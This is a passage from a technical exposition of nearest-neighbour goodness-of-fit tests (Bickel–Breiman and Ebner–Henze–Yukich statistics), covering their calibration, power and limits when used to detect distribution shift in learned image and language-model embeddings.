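Computing $C_i$ exactly means integrating $g$ over a ball. Bickel and Breiman avoided the integral by multiplying the density at the centre by the ball's volume, $V(R)=v_mR^m$ in $m$ dimensions. Their statistic for each input is

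$$W_i=\exp\{-n\,g(X_i)\,V(R_i)\}.$$

For example, take 1,000 points spread uniformly over the unit square, where $g=1$, and suppose that one of them has its nearest neighbour at distance 0.03. The circle with that radius has area 0.00283, so $nV=2.83$ and $W=0.059$. About 6% of the points in an unshifted batch would be at least this isolated. The formula for finite $n$ gives $(1-0.00283)^{999}$, which is also about 0.059. Where $g$ was only 0.25, the same distance would give $W=0.49$, which is ordinary.

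A shift changes the distribution of these values. Too many are near 1 where the batch is denser than $g$ predicts, because neighbours are closer together than expected, and too many are near 0 where it is sparser.

### Dependence between neighbouring balls

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of uniformity, finds the largest difference between the share of values below each level and the share expected there. Its published tables do not apply to the $W_i$, because they assume independent values and the $W_i$ are not independent. Two inputs that are each other's nearest neighbours have exactly the same radius. In the plane, about 62% of inputs belong to such a pair where the density is locally constant. A batch of 1,000 inputs would then contain about 310 pairs and about 690 distinct radii.

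Inputs that do not form a pair can also affect each other, because their balls overlap. On a line, an input has $W\le w$ only if the gaps on both sides of it are long enough, and each gap is long enough with probability $\sqrt w$. Two successive inputs share the gap between them, so both have $W\le w$ if three gaps are long enough. This has probability $w^{3/2}$, compared with $w^2$ if the values were independent. For $w=0.05$, the probability is 1.1% instead of 0.25%, so isolated inputs tend to cluster.

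Bickel and Breiman dealt with the dependence by proving a limit theorem for all the $W_i$ together. Let $F_n(w)$ be the share of the $W_i$ that are at most $w$. For an unshifted batch, the random curve $\sqrt n\,(F_n(w)-w)$ tends to a Gaussian process, a random curve whose heights at any finite set of levels are jointly normal. Schilling (1983), in *Goodness of Fit Testing in $\mathbb{R}^m$ Based on the Weighted Empirical Distribution*, notes that this limit does not depend on $g$, so tests based on the curve are asymptotically distribution-free. The limit does depend on the dimension, because overlaps between balls do. In principle, one table of thresholds for each dimension would therefore work for every density.

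The size of the error from ignoring dependence is visible in an experiment from particle physics. Williams (2010), in *How good are your fits?*, simulated decays of a particle, each described by a point in the plane, and tested the simulated data against the density that had generated them. He sorted the $W_i$ from smallest to largest and used

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^n\left(W_{(i)}-\frac in\right)^2,$$

where $W_{(i)}$ is the i-th smallest value. For independent uniform values, $T$ should exceed 0.45 about 5% of the time. Among 100 data sets of each size, it exceeded 0.45 in 17% of those with 10,000 points, 12% of those with 1,000 and 21% of those with 100. The cut-off that would have produced about 5% was 0.7.

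Dependence among the values is a more likely explanation for the excess than Williams's, which is that the values are only approximately uniform. The results did not change when he replaced the shortcut $g(X_i)V(R_i)$ with a numerical integral over the ball, and with exact coverage each value is uniform to within a tiny error at $n=10{,}000$.

The variance formula in *Gaussian Limits for Generalized Spacings* (Baryshnikov, Penrose and Yukich, 2009) gives a rough check on Williams's cut-off of 0.7 for two-dimensional data. The formula adds the covariances between neighbouring balls to the variance of a single value, then subtracts a correction for the fixed batch size. Applied to the share of values below each level, it implies that the average of $T$ is 0.226 in one dimension and approaches 0.278 as the dimension grows, compared with 0.167 for independent values. Raising the cut-off of 0.45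 in the same proportions gives 0.61 and 0.75, and Williams's 0.7 lies between them.

### Thresholds in more than one dimension

The limiting process is Gaussian, but above one dimension the exact distribution of $T$ is still intractable because it depends on integrals over the intersections of balls. In *An Infinite-Dimensional Approximation for Nearest Neighbor Goodness of Fit Tests* (1983), Schilling let the dimension tend to infinity after the sample size. This simplifies the geometry because, in high dimensions, two overlapping balls of similar size typically share a vanishing fraction of their volume, and the integrals reduce to products. Schilling could then tabulate thresholds for $m=1$ and $m=\infty$ and use them to approximate the thresholds for dimensions in between.

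He compared the two with simulations in three and five dimensions. According to a review of *An infinite-dimensional approximation* on the mathematics portal MaRDI, the unweighted test's one-dimensional thresholds are liberal, meaning they produce too many false alarms, and the infinite-dimensional ones are conservative. The averages of 0.226 and 0.278 are consistent with this. An operator who wants the false-alarm rate to stay below the stated rate should therefore use the thresholds for $m=\infty$.

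That advice assumes enough data for the shortcut $g(X_i)V(R_i)$ to be accurate, and the amount needed grows rapidly with the dimension. In the unit square, a circle with a thousandth of the area has radius 0.018, and only about 7% of points are close enough to an edge for such a circle around them to cross it. In the ten-dimensional unit cube, a ball with a thousandth of the volume has radius 0.46, so practically every such ball extends outside the cube, where there are no data. The shortcut treats $g$ as 1 there too, so it overstates the coverage and pushes $W$ towards 0 even when the batch has not shifted.

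Simulation avoids both problems when the user can draw samples from $g$. The user generates many batches of size $n$ and computes $T$ for each. The p-value is the share of all batches, including the real one, with a $T$ at least as large as the real batch's. The dependence and the error of the shortcut are the same in the simulated batches as in a real unshifted batch, so the test is calibrated for any $n$ and $m$. Rolke (2026), in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, uses simulation to find p-values for this and most other goodness-of-fit tests. On modern computers, the distribution-free limit mainly saves computing time when the density is known. It matters more for a learned embedding, where the density is unknown and nobody can simulate from it.

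### How small a shift the test can detect

Zhou and Jammalamadaka (1993) worked with exact coverages and studied sums of the form

$$S_h=\sum_{i=1}^n h(nC_i)$$

for a function $h$ that the user chooses. They proved that, with suitable centring and scaling, $S_h$ has a normal limit under the null hypothesis, which makes the threshold easier to compute than that of $T$. Baryshnikov and colleagues extended the result to k-th nearest neighbours and to batches that have shifted by a fixed amount. Their proof requires densities that are bounded, and bounded away from zero, on a common convex region of finite size. Under the null hypothesis, the limiting variance depends on $h$, $k$ and $m$ but not on $g$. *Multivariate goodness-of-fit on flat and curved spaces via nearest neighbor distances* (2016) extends such sums to curved surfaces.

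The choice $h(x)=e^{-x}$ gives the average of the $W$ values (with exact coverage), and for this choice it is possible to follow the effect of a shift all the way through. Suppose that the batch really has density $f$. The distance from $X_i$ to its nearest neighbour then depends on $f$, while the user still computes the coverage from $g$. If both densities are nearly constant inside the ball, $nC_i$ is an exponential variable multiplied by $g/f$, and the mean of $e^{-nC_i}$ at that point is $f/(f+g)$. Averaging over the batch gives

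$$\int\frac{f(x)^2}{f(x)+g(x)}\,dx.$$

This equals 1/2 when $f=g$ and is larger for every other $f$. So, given enough data, a test that rejects when the average is large will detect any fixed shift that meets the theorem's conditions.

A small shift can leave the mean of $W$ almost unchanged. Let $g$ be uniform on the unit square, and let the batch have density $1+\delta$ in the left half and $1-\delta$ in the right half. For $\delta=0.1$, the mean of $W$ is 0.524 on the left and 0.474 on the right. Since 55% of the batch falls on the left, the overall mean is 0.5013. The deviations from 0.5 in the two halves nearly cancel, leaving a difference of about $\delta^2/8$.

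The same cancellation occurs for any small shift, because a density that rises in one place must fall in another. The average moves in proportion to $\delta^2$, while its random error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so the test can detect the shift only if $\delta$ is at least of order $n^{-1/4}$. This rate is the test's detection threshold. Zhou and Jammalamadaka proved that their tests detect shifts of order $n^{-1/4}$ in dimensions below 8. Nearest-neighbour two-sample tests have the same threshold in those dimensions.

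A rough calculation suggests where the 8 comes from. A ball reflects the average density inside it, which for a smooth shift differs from the density at the centre by an amount proportional to the squared radius, which is of order $n^{-2/m}$. The first-order cancellation therefore leaves a remainder of order $\delta n^{-2/m}$. With $\delta=n^{-1/4}$, this remainder is small compared with the random error $n^{-1/2}$ only if $2/m>1/4$, which means $m<8$. In higher dimensions the simple calculation no longer applies.

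A test aimed at a known alternative does much better. Someone who suspects that the left half of the square contains too many points can count them. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, the expected count is 5,500 instead of 5,000, and the standard deviation is 50, so the shift is ten standard deviations. With $\delta=0.01$, the shift is one standard deviation. This test has a detection threshold of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.01 at this sample size, compared with 0.1 for $n^{-1/4}$.

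The constants omitted from these rates make the nearest-neighbour test look worse here. The formula of Baryshnikov and colleagues gives the average $W$ a standard error between 0.0030 and 0.0038 at $n=10{,}000$, depending on the dimension. A perturbation of $\delta=0.1$ shifts the average by 0.00125, or about 0.4 standard errors, which is too small to detect reliably. The shift reaches one standard error only when $\delta$ is about 0.16.

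Schilling's weighted test can avoid the loss caused by cancellation between regions. It multiplies each input's contribution by a weight $w(X_i)$ that depends on where the input lies. In the example, $W_i-1/2$ can be given weight $+1$ in the left half and $-1$ in the right half. The high values on the left and the low values on the right then both raise the average. For $\delta=0.1$, it rises by 0.025, or about six standard errors, compared with 0.4 standard errors without the weights.

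Schilling proved that weighted tests have power against contiguous alternatives, which approach $g$ so quickly (typically at the rate $n^{-1/2}$) that no test can separate them from $g$ with certainty. These tests also remain essentially distribution-free under the null hypothesis. But the optimal weight depends on the alternative. If the extra density were in the upper half of the square instead of the left half, the weights $+1$ and $-1$ would restore the cancellation. The user therefore has to know roughly where the shift will occur, and someone who knows that could also count points, as above.

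*Some parametric tests based on sample spacings* (Singh and Misra, 2021) describes the same trade-off for tests based on spacings, which in one dimension are the probabilities that the hypothesised distribution assigns to the gaps between successive data points. Goodness-of-fit tests that sum a function of the spacings detect only shifts of order $n^{-1/4}$ or larger. Singh and Misra instead assume that the true distribution belongs to a family with a few unknown parameters. Their test statistic is the difference between the sum at the hypothesised parameter values and the sum at the values that fit the data best. This test detects shifts of order $n^{-1/2}$, including in multivariate data, where nearest-neighbour balls replace the gaps. Because it is designed for shifts within the assumed family, it has no comparable guarantee against other shifts.

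### Power in simulations

Williams also tested fitted densities that were wrong. The true model of the decays combined several short-lived intermediate particles with a faint background. He fitted one density without an intermediate particle responsible for 10% of decays, which caused a large error in a small region. He fitted another without the background, responsible for 1% of decays, which caused a small error across the whole region. With the corrected cut-off of 0.7, the nearest-neighbour test rejected these densities at the following rates.

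| Points per data set | Missing particle (10%) | Missing background (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 5% |
| 100 | 6% | 7% |

The test had essentially no power against the missing background, since unshifted data sets also produce about 5% rejections. This pattern is consistent with the test responding to the square of the relative shift, which gives one large local error far more weight than a faint error spread over the whole region. However, a test based on the distances between all pairs of points, with a well-chosen length scale, rejected the second density in 81% of data sets with 10,000 points and the first in every data set with 1,000 points.

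Williams recommends plotting the $W$ values as a quick diagnostic, which needs no simulated data and can reveal a badly wrong density, but he does not think the p-values are worth computing. He also found that when the form of the density was correct, fitting 13 free parameters to the data before the test hardly changed its rejection rate.

Rolke's broader comparison is no more favourable to the Bickel–Breiman test. Rolke used samples of 250 points with a range of null hypotheses and alternatives, and tuned each alternative so that the best test had power of about 80% to 90%. Over the two-dimensional cases, the Bickel–Breiman test had a mean power of 19%, the lowest of 11 methods. It came within 10% of the best method's power in only 2% of cases. A chi-square test on a 5-by-5 grid, which compares expected and observed counts in 25 cells, had a mean power of 79%.

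One of Rolke's cases adds a horizontal stripe to uniform data while keeping the distribution of each coordinate uniform. The chi-square test detected the stripe 95% of the time, and the Bickel–Breiman test detected it 8% of the time. With 250 points, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.25 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.06, so a weak result for a nearest-neighbour test is unsurprising.

The comparison with chi-square tests matters less for embeddings, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension and Rolke considers chi-square tests feasible only in two dimensions. His five-dimensional comparison omits the Bickel–Breiman test. Williams expects every distance-based test to lose power as the dimension rises, and advises a simulation study before using one in more than four dimensions.

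### A single input

A deployed detector usually has to judge one input at a time. Suppose that the operator has $n$ reference points drawn from $g$ and receives a single new input at $x$. It may seem natural to compute the coverage of the ball around $x$ that reaches to the nearest reference point, and to flag the input if the coverage is unusually large. But the derivation above never used the fact that the centre of the ball came from $g$. For any fixed $x$,

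$$P(C>p)=(1-p)^n,$$

with the exponent $n$ because all the reference points are now possible neighbours. The coverage has the same distribution whether $x$ is a typical input or lies far from all the data. A test based on exact coverage with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore flags 5% of foreign inputs, exactly like an alarm that sounds at random.

For example, let $g$ be the one-dimensional standard normal density and take 1,000 reference points. The median coverage is 0.00069 wherever the input lies. At $x=0$, in the middle of the data, an interval with that coverage extends only 0.00087 to either side. At $x=10$, the nearest reference point is the largest of the 1,000, typically about 3.2, so the interval extends about 6.8 to either side. Yet it covers the same probability because it contains only the extreme tail of the distribution, so $e^{-nC}$ is 0.5 in both cases.

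The raw distances, however, differ by a factor of nearly 8,000. For a given $x$, the probability that the nearest reference point lies farther than $r$ is $(1-p_x(r))^n$, where $p_x(r)$ is the coverage of the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, and this probability depends on the local density. Converting the distances to coverage gives the statistic a known null distribution by removing exactly the information that identifies a single foreign input.

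The plug-in version $g(x)V(R)$ does react to the input at $x=10$, but not because of the neighbour distance. The density there is about $7.7\times10^{-23}$ and the interval has length 13.6, so

$$n\,g(x)\,V(R)\approx1000\times7.7\times10^{-23}\times13.6\approx10^{-18}.$$

An ordinary input would typically have a value near 1. This result is tiny only because the known density is low at the input, even though the long distance increases it. The plug-in version's approximation fails badly here because the density varies enormously inside the interval. An operator who knows $g$ could flag the input for its low density without using any neighbours.

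If an operator does not know $g$ and substitutes a k-NN density estimate based on the same neighbour at distance $R$, the statistic carries no information. The estimate equals $1/(nV(R))$, so $n\hat g(x)V(R)$ is exactly 1 for every input.

Averaging over many new inputs does not help if each input's nearest neighbour is taken from the reference sample. The individual coverages of a thousand photographs of shoes would have the same distribution as those of a thousand photographs of lesions. The batch test works because it measures distances between new inputs. Their spacing reflects their actual density $f$, while the coverage is calculated from the expected density $g$, so any difference between the two affects the coverage values.

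The test therefore needs a batch containing a fair number of foreign inputs, with neighbours sought within the batch. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of a batch of 1,000 is foreign and clusters together where $g$ is practically zero. The foreign inputs' own values are then close to 1, and the formula for the mean of $W$ gives an increase of about $\varepsilon/4$. The standard error is 0.010 to 0.012, so a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an even chance of detecting them only when about 60 to 80 of the 1,000 inputs are foreign.

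## The test on curved surfaces and its use on learned embeddings

The limit theorem of Baryshnikov and colleagues applies to data that fill a convex region with as many dimensions as the data have coordinates. Embeddings scaled to length 1 instead lie on the surface of a sphere, and may occupy only a lower-dimensional part of it. Ebner, Henze and Yukich extended nearest-neighbour tests to such surfaces in *Multivariate goodness-of-fit on flat and curved spaces via nearest neighbor distances*. Their test still requires a known density, as well as the dimension of the surface.

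### The statistic and its limit

Suppose that the batch $X_1,\dots,X_n$ lies on a smooth surface of dimension $m$, and that the null hypothesis specifies a density $f_0$ on that surface. Let $R_{i,k}$ be the distance from $X_i$ to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. The user picks a power $\alpha>0$ and a number of neighbours $J$, and computes

$$\frac Tn=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^J\bigl(n\,f_0(X_i)\,v_m R_{i,k}^m\bigr)^\alpha.$$

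The quantity in brackets is $n$ times Bickel and Breiman's approximate coverage. For $J=1$, the statistic differs from theirs only in using a power of this quantity, $x$, instead of $e^{-x}$.

The test measures distances straight through the surrounding space, not along the surface. In *Limit theory for point processes in manifolds*, Penrose and Yukich (2011) proved the theorems that justify this. As the batch grows, a point's neighbours get closer to it, and a small patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat. In the limit, the neighbours behave like points scattered at random on the plane tangent to the surface at that point.

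If the batch really has density $f$, the Gamma law for neighbour distances implies that the α-th power of $n f v_m R_{i,k}^m$ has a limiting mean of $\Gamma(k+\alpha)/\Gamma(k)$. Using $f_0$ in place of $f$ multiplies that power by $(f_0/f)^\alpha$, and averaging over the batch gives the law of large numbers

$$\frac Tn\longrightarrow\sum_{k=1}^J\frac{\Gamma(k+\alpha)}{\Gamma(k)}\int f_0(x)^\alpha f(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx.$$

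The integral is called the α-entropy between $f_0$ and $f$. It equals 1 when the two densities agree. For α between 0 and 1, it is less than 1 whenever they differ, so the test rejects when $T$ is small. For $\alpha=1/2$, one minus the integral is the squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

At $\alpha=1$ the integrand is $f_0$. A region that is denser than expected has smaller balls but more of them, and the two effects cancel exactly. The limit is then the same for every $f$ that is positive wherever $f_0$ is, so the test has negligible power against any of them.

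The ordinary sphere is a convenient example because the part of it within straight-line distance $r$ of a point has area exactly $\pi r^2$. Take $J=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and a uniform $f_0$. If the data are uniform on the whole sphere, $T/n$ tends to $\Gamma(1.5)=0.886$. If they are uniform on only half of it, their density there is twice $f_0$, the integral is $\sqrt2/2$, and $T/n$ tends to 0.627. Ebner and colleagues simulated unshifted batches of 200 points and found a 5% cut-off of 0.83, so a test on 200 points would almost always detect the empty half.

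For $\alpha$ above 1, the test rejects when $T$ is large. Ebner and colleagues describe it as consistent against every fixed alternative, meaning that its power tends to 1 as the batch grows. But their proof that the integral exceeds 1 needs $f$ to be positive wherever $f_0$ is. On the half-filled sphere with $\alpha=2$, the limit falls from 2 to 0.5, so a test that rejects only for large values misses the change. An operator could easily run into this problem, because a batch with images from only one of ten classes also leaves most of the expected region empty. An $\alpha$ below 1 is therefore the safer choice.

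The threshold can be calculated using the central limit theorem. $T$ minus its mean, divided by $\sqrt n$, tends to a normal distribution whose variance under the null hypothesis again does not depend on $f_0$. Ebner and colleagues had no usable formula for the variance, so they estimated it from 100,000 simulated batches. For $\alpha=0.5$ and $J=1$ in two dimensions, the estimate was 0.22 at every batch size from 50 to 1,500. With 200 points, the standard error of $T/n$ is therefore 0.033, and the normal approximation gives a 5% cut-off of 0.83, the same as the simulated cut-off.

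Larger powers need more data, because a few isolated points dominate the sum. For $\alpha=2$ and $J=1$ the variance was 13.8 with 50 points and about 16 with 1,000 or more. For $\alpha=5$ the variance more than doubled as the number of points rose from 44 to 1,163.

The test is about as sensitive to foreign inputs as Bickel and Breiman's. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch lies where $f_0$ is zero, the integral for $\alpha=0.5$ is $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$, and $T/n$ falls by about $0.44\,\varepsilon$. In a two-dimensional batch of 1,000 inputs, the test has an even chance of raising an alarm when about 55 are foreign. Small, smooth shifts are as hard to detect as before, because the integral again changes only with the square of the shift. Ebner and colleagues conjecture that their test can detect shifts of order $n^{-1/4}$, but Zhou and Jammalamadaka's proof doesn't cover powers.

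### How power depends on tuning

Ebner and colleagues tested for uniformity on the unit square, the circle and the sphere. They ran 10,000 replications of each case and simulated the critical values to hold the false-alarm rate at 5%. The table shows the power with 50 points and 20 neighbours. The Rayleigh test, an older test of uniformity, uses only the distance between the average of all the points and the centre. The last column shows the better of the Kuiper and Watson tests on the circle, and the Jupp test on the sphere.

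| Alternative | α = 0.5 | α = 2 | α = 5 | Rayleigh | Other classical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, one peak | 42% | 1% | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Circle, two opposite peaks | 98% | 0% | 6% | 6% | 63% |
| Sphere, one peak | 27% | 2% | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| Sphere, two opposite peaks | 100% | 0% | 8% | 10% | 99% |

The Rayleigh test works well against a single peak, because the peak pulls the average of the points off-centre. No setting that Ebner and colleagues tried beat it in this case, on either surface or at any batch size. With 200 points on the sphere, for instance, its power was 94%, compared with 90% for their best setting. The Rayleigh test is almost useless against two opposite peaks, because they leave the average near the centre.

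The drop from 98% to 0% on the circle comes entirely from changing α. A power of 0% is lower than the false-alarm rate, so the two peaks must push the statistic away from its rejection region. The likely reason is that the 20 nearest neighbours make up 40% of the batch. Most points lie in one of the peaks, and their 20 nearest neighbours are closer than they would be under uniformity, so the balls are small and $T$ falls. The test with $\alpha=0.5$ then rejects, because it rejects small values, while the test with $\alpha=2$ does not. With two neighbours instead of 20, the test with $\alpha=2$ had a power of 41%.

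On the square, the alternative was a uniform background with about 37% of the points in two clumps. With 200 points and $\alpha=0.5$, the power rose from 25% for one neighbour to 91% for ten and 100% for 25. Extra neighbours help because they make the measurement less noisy. With $\alpha=2$, the power rose to 70% at six neighbours and then fell to 1% at 25. A rival test based on each point's distance to the edge of the square reached 89%, so the nearest-neighbour test with $\alpha=0.5$ needed about ten neighbours to beat it. (A second alternative on the square has dependent points, a problem that belongs with input streams.)

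An operator cannot determine the best setting from an unshifted sample, and Ebner and colleagues leave how to choose α and $J$ from data as an open problem. Trying several settings on the same batch and reporting the smallest p-value invalidates the false-alarm guarantee.

Ebner and colleagues tested whether gamma-ray bursts, flashes of radiation from distant galaxies, are spread evenly over the sky. For 1,163 bursts recorded by the Swift telescope, their test with $\alpha=0.5$ and one neighbour gave a p-value of about 0.000003, compared with 0.27 for the Rayleigh test. They suggest that errors in the recorded positions may explain the rejection. A test for any departure from $f_0$ also detects departures caused by the instrument, so a batch of images from a new camera could fail the test for the same reason.

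### A density that has to be estimated

Sun and colleagues work with 512-dimensional embeddings from a CIFAR-10 classifier, scaled to length 1 so that they lie on a known sphere. The classifier is a standard ResNet, whose penultimate outputs are averages of non-negative numbers. Every coordinate of an embedding is therefore at least zero, which confines the embeddings to a fraction $2^{-512}$ of the sphere. A test for uniformity on the whole sphere would reject every ordinary batch, so the operator has to estimate the real density of the embeddings and test against that.

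Suppose the estimate comes from distances to a reference sample of $N$ embeddings. If $S_i$ is the distance from $X_i$ to its K-th nearest neighbour there, the estimated density is $K/(N v_m S_i^m)$, and the bracket in the statistic becomes

$$K\,\frac nN\left(\frac{R_{i,k}}{S_i}\right)^m.$$

The unknown density has dropped out, but the null distribution has changed. For the nearest neighbour in the batch, the bracket used to behave like an exponential variable and now behaves like $K$ times an exponential variable divided by an independent Gamma variable with shape $K$. This increases the mean of its α-th power by a factor of $K^\alpha\,\Gamma(K-\alpha)/\Gamma(K)$.

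Even when the factor is close to 1, it causes many false rejections. For $\alpha=2$ and $K=50$ it is 1.063, which raises the mean of $T/n$ from 2 to 2.13. In a two-dimensional batch of 1,000 points, this shifts the statistic one standard error towards rejection. A test that keeps the old threshold then flags about 26% of ordinary batches instead of 5%, before counting the extra noise from the density estimate. With $K=10$ the mean is 2.78, and the test flags practically every ordinary batch.

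For $\alpha=0.5$ the same error makes the test too conservative. With $K=10$ the mean rises from 0.886 to 0.921, moving it more than two standard errors further from the rejection region. False alarms almost disappear, but a real shift has to offset this increase before the test can detect it.

These figures assume that the density is constant inside each ball. Any smoothing error adds to them, and larger batches make it worse. Suppose the operator fixes an estimate $\hat f$ and then tests batches from the true in-distribution density. The test is designed to detect every difference from the density it is given, including any error in $\hat f$. For $\alpha=0.5$ and $J=1$, an in-distribution batch has an even chance of failing once the squared Hellinger distance between $\hat f$ and the true density reaches about $0.87/\sqrt n$, which is 0.028 for a batch of 1,000 and 0.009 for a batch of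 10,000.

A parametric model can meet this standard only in low dimensions. Fitting a correctly specified model with $p$ parameters to $N$ points leaves an expected squared Hellinger distance of about $p/(8N)$, as long as that value is small. With CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class, a normal distribution in 20 dimensions has 230 parameters and an expected squared distance of about 0.006. In 512 dimensions it has 131,840 parameters and the formula gives 3.3, which is too large for the approximation to hold. A direct calculation gives a value near the maximum of 1. A normal model is doubtful anyway, because Sun and colleagues rejected normality for every class.

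Ebner and colleagues propose using a density with estimated parameters in the statistic, but they list the theory for this as an open problem. Their theorems therefore do not give a threshold for a learned embedding, although flow models, which are networks with an explicit density, offer another way to obtain one.

### The dimension of the data

The exponent $m$ must also be correct. Suppose the data have dimension 10, so that nearest-neighbour distances shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/10}$. With the correct exponent, $nR^{10}$ stays the same size as the batch grows. With an exponent of 11, $nR^{11}$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/10}$, which is 0.34 at $n=50{,}000$, ignoring any change in the constants. For $\alpha=0.5$ and $J=1$, the expected value of the statistic then falls from 0.886 to about 0.52, and the test flags every ordinary batch. With an exponent of 9, the statistic is too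 large, and the test flags nothing.

In a batch of 1,000 with a true dimension of 20, even an error of about 0.1 in the dimension $m$ moves the statistic by one standard error. Using the full dimension of the sphere, 511, instead of 20 would multiply the scaled volumes by roughly $10^{-115}$ at $n=50{,}000$.

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension for image classifiers are near 20, but they differ by more than 0.1. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, studied the 512-dimensional embeddings of a ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes. Their preferred method, which measures distances along a graph of neighbouring points, gave 16 with four neighbours and 23 with fifteen, and they settled on 19. Estimates from an older nearest-neighbour method fell from 25 to 16 over the same range, in a table labelled ResNet-101. *An unsupervised tour through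 the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) used 90,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-152, and also found that the estimate falls as the neighbourhood grows.

Sampling noise is far too small to explain such a spread. Penrose and Yukich analysed the Levina–Bickel estimator, a widely used method that infers dimension from how fast the distances to successive neighbours grow. The estimator converges to the true dimension on a smooth surface if the density is bounded above and away from zero. Its variance is at most about $m^2/((k-3)n)$ when it uses $k$ neighbours and ignores very distant ones. For $m=20$, $k=10$ and 50,000 points, the standard error would be at most about 0.03. Estimates that differ by whole dimensions must therefore reflect bias, or data that don't have a single dimension.

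Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give a reason to distrust the estimates altogether. They prove that a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, cannot raise the dimension of the data. Nearly every layer of a neural network is such a map. Yet they found that estimates from the common estimators rise in the early layers and fall in later ones, in image classifiers, in single ImageNet classes and in language models. The estimators also fall further below the truth as the true dimension increases, but a steady bias of that kind could not explain the rise, because the true dimension cannot increase through these layers.

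Schulte and Rügamer explain this by the ratios of neighbour distances that these estimators use. In the early layers of the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. This pushed the ratios towards 1, which raised the estimated dimension. They suggest that the estimates mostly reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

The theorem concerns the dimension at infinitely small scales, while the test uses balls whose size depends on the batch. A dimension estimated at the scale of those balls might still be the most useful exponent in practice, but this is unproven. The two dimensions clearly differ for language models. A model with a finite vocabulary can receive only countably many token sequences, so Schulte and Rügamer conclude that its embeddings have dimension zero. The density that the test assumes on an m-dimensional surface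 then does not exist, even if the point cloud closely resembles such a surface.

In 20 dimensions, curvature can distort the statistic even when the dimension and density are correct. For 50,000 points spread uniformly over a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.68, which is too far to treat the surface in between as flat. The formula $v_mR^m$ overstates the area within that distance by a factor of about 2.7, which raises the statistic for $\alpha=0.5$ from 0.886 to about 1.45. The user can correct for this on a known sphere, but the curvature of an embedding's surface is unknown.

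Noise that scatters the data slightly off the surface causes a related problem. Once the scatter is comparable to the distance between neighbours, that distance also depends on the extra dimensions. Penrose and Yukich state that their limit theorems can be adapted to noise that shrinks at the same rate as the distance between neighbours. But the constants then depend on the size of the noise relative to the local spacing, and hence on the density, so a single table of thresholds would no longer work for every $f_0$.

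### Clusters, gaps and a fixed number of neighbours

The theorems also require compact support, meaning the data occupy a closed region of finite size. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 guarantees this. The density must stay above some positive level everywhere in that region, which is harder to satisfy. Penrose and Yukich need this lower bound so that distant points have practically no influence on a point's nearest neighbours. Where the density approaches zero, a point's nearest neighbour may be far away, where the density is quite different.

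A classifier's embeddings form one or more clusters per class. The condition can still hold, because the region may consist of several separate pieces as long as the density is high enough on each. Ambiguous images scattered sparsely between the clusters would violate it, as would strongly collapsed classes, whose density has no useful upper bound.

The classes may also differ in dimension. *An unsupervised tour* measured the dimension of 895 ImageNet classes in the network's final class scores and found values from 13 to 29, averaging 19. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also treats each class of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as a separate surface and averages the dimensions. An average can't be used as the exponent here because it would be wrong for most classes. An operator could test each class separately with its own density and dimension, but would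 then need enough images of every class in the batch.

That is a serious constraint for a model with many classes. In a batch of 1,000 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 37% of the images are the only one from their class. The nearest neighbour of each such image belongs to another class, so the ball around it spans the gap between clusters. If that gap is three times the usual distance within a class and $m=20$, the ball's volume is too large by a factor of $3^{20}$, or 3.5 billion. Even after taking the square root, a few such images would dominate the sum.

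Penrose and Yukich describe an extreme version of this problem for the Levina–Bickel estimator. Their surface has two separate pieces, placed so that every point on one is equally far from every point on the other. If a sample point is alone on its piece, all its neighbour distances are equal and the estimated dimension is infinite. Ignoring neighbours beyond a fixed distance removes the problem. This would also help with isolated images, although it changes the statistic and therefore its threshold.

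The theory keeps $J$ fixed as the batch grows, so the $J$ nearest neighbours should be a tiny part of the batch, close enough for the density to be roughly constant. The settings with the most power in the simulations often used 20 or 25 neighbours in a batch of 50 to 200, where the theory is inaccurate and only simulation gives a reliable threshold. Even in a batch of 1,000 images from ten classes, each class has only about 100 images, so 20 neighbours are a fifth of a cluster.

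### A null distribution from held-out batches

Because the density is unknown, an operator cannot simulate batches from it, but can instead use real in-distribution images that were not used to train the network or to estimate the density and dimension. The operator splits these images into batches the same size as the new batch and ranks the new batch's value of $T$ among theirs. For $\alpha=0.5$, small values of $T$ count as extreme.

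This test is calibrated if the held-out batches and an unshifted new batch are exchangeable, even when $\hat f$ is inaccurate, the exponent is wrong or some balls stretch between clusters.

Calibrating the test with held-out batches requires a lot of data. A p-value of 5% needs at least 19 batches, or 19,000 images for batches of 1,000. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, which make ten such batches, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 9%. Batches of 500 allow a p-value of 1/21, just under 5%, but the standard error of the statistic is then about 40% larger.

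Drawing many overlapping batches from the same pool does not fully solve this problem, because the overlap hides some of the variation. If the statistic behaved like a simple average, repeated batches of 1,000 from a pool of 10,000 would raise a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to about 7%. Drawing with replacement is worse for a nearest-neighbour statistic, because nearly a tenth of the images in such a batch would have an exact copy in it, at distance zero. The copies lower the simulated values of $T$ and therefore the threshold, so the test would miss shifts it should catch.

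Ranking against held-out batches also means no longer using the theoretical null distribution, which was the reason for preferring this statistic to a plain average of distances. The same procedure would give any other function of the batch the same false-alarm guarantee, without requiring a density or a dimension. The theorem about power no longer applies either, because the α-entropy limit holds only for the true $f_0$ and $m$. With estimates, some shifts may leave $T$ unchanged or move it in the wrong direction, and the operator can identify those shifts only by trying the test on examples of shifted data.

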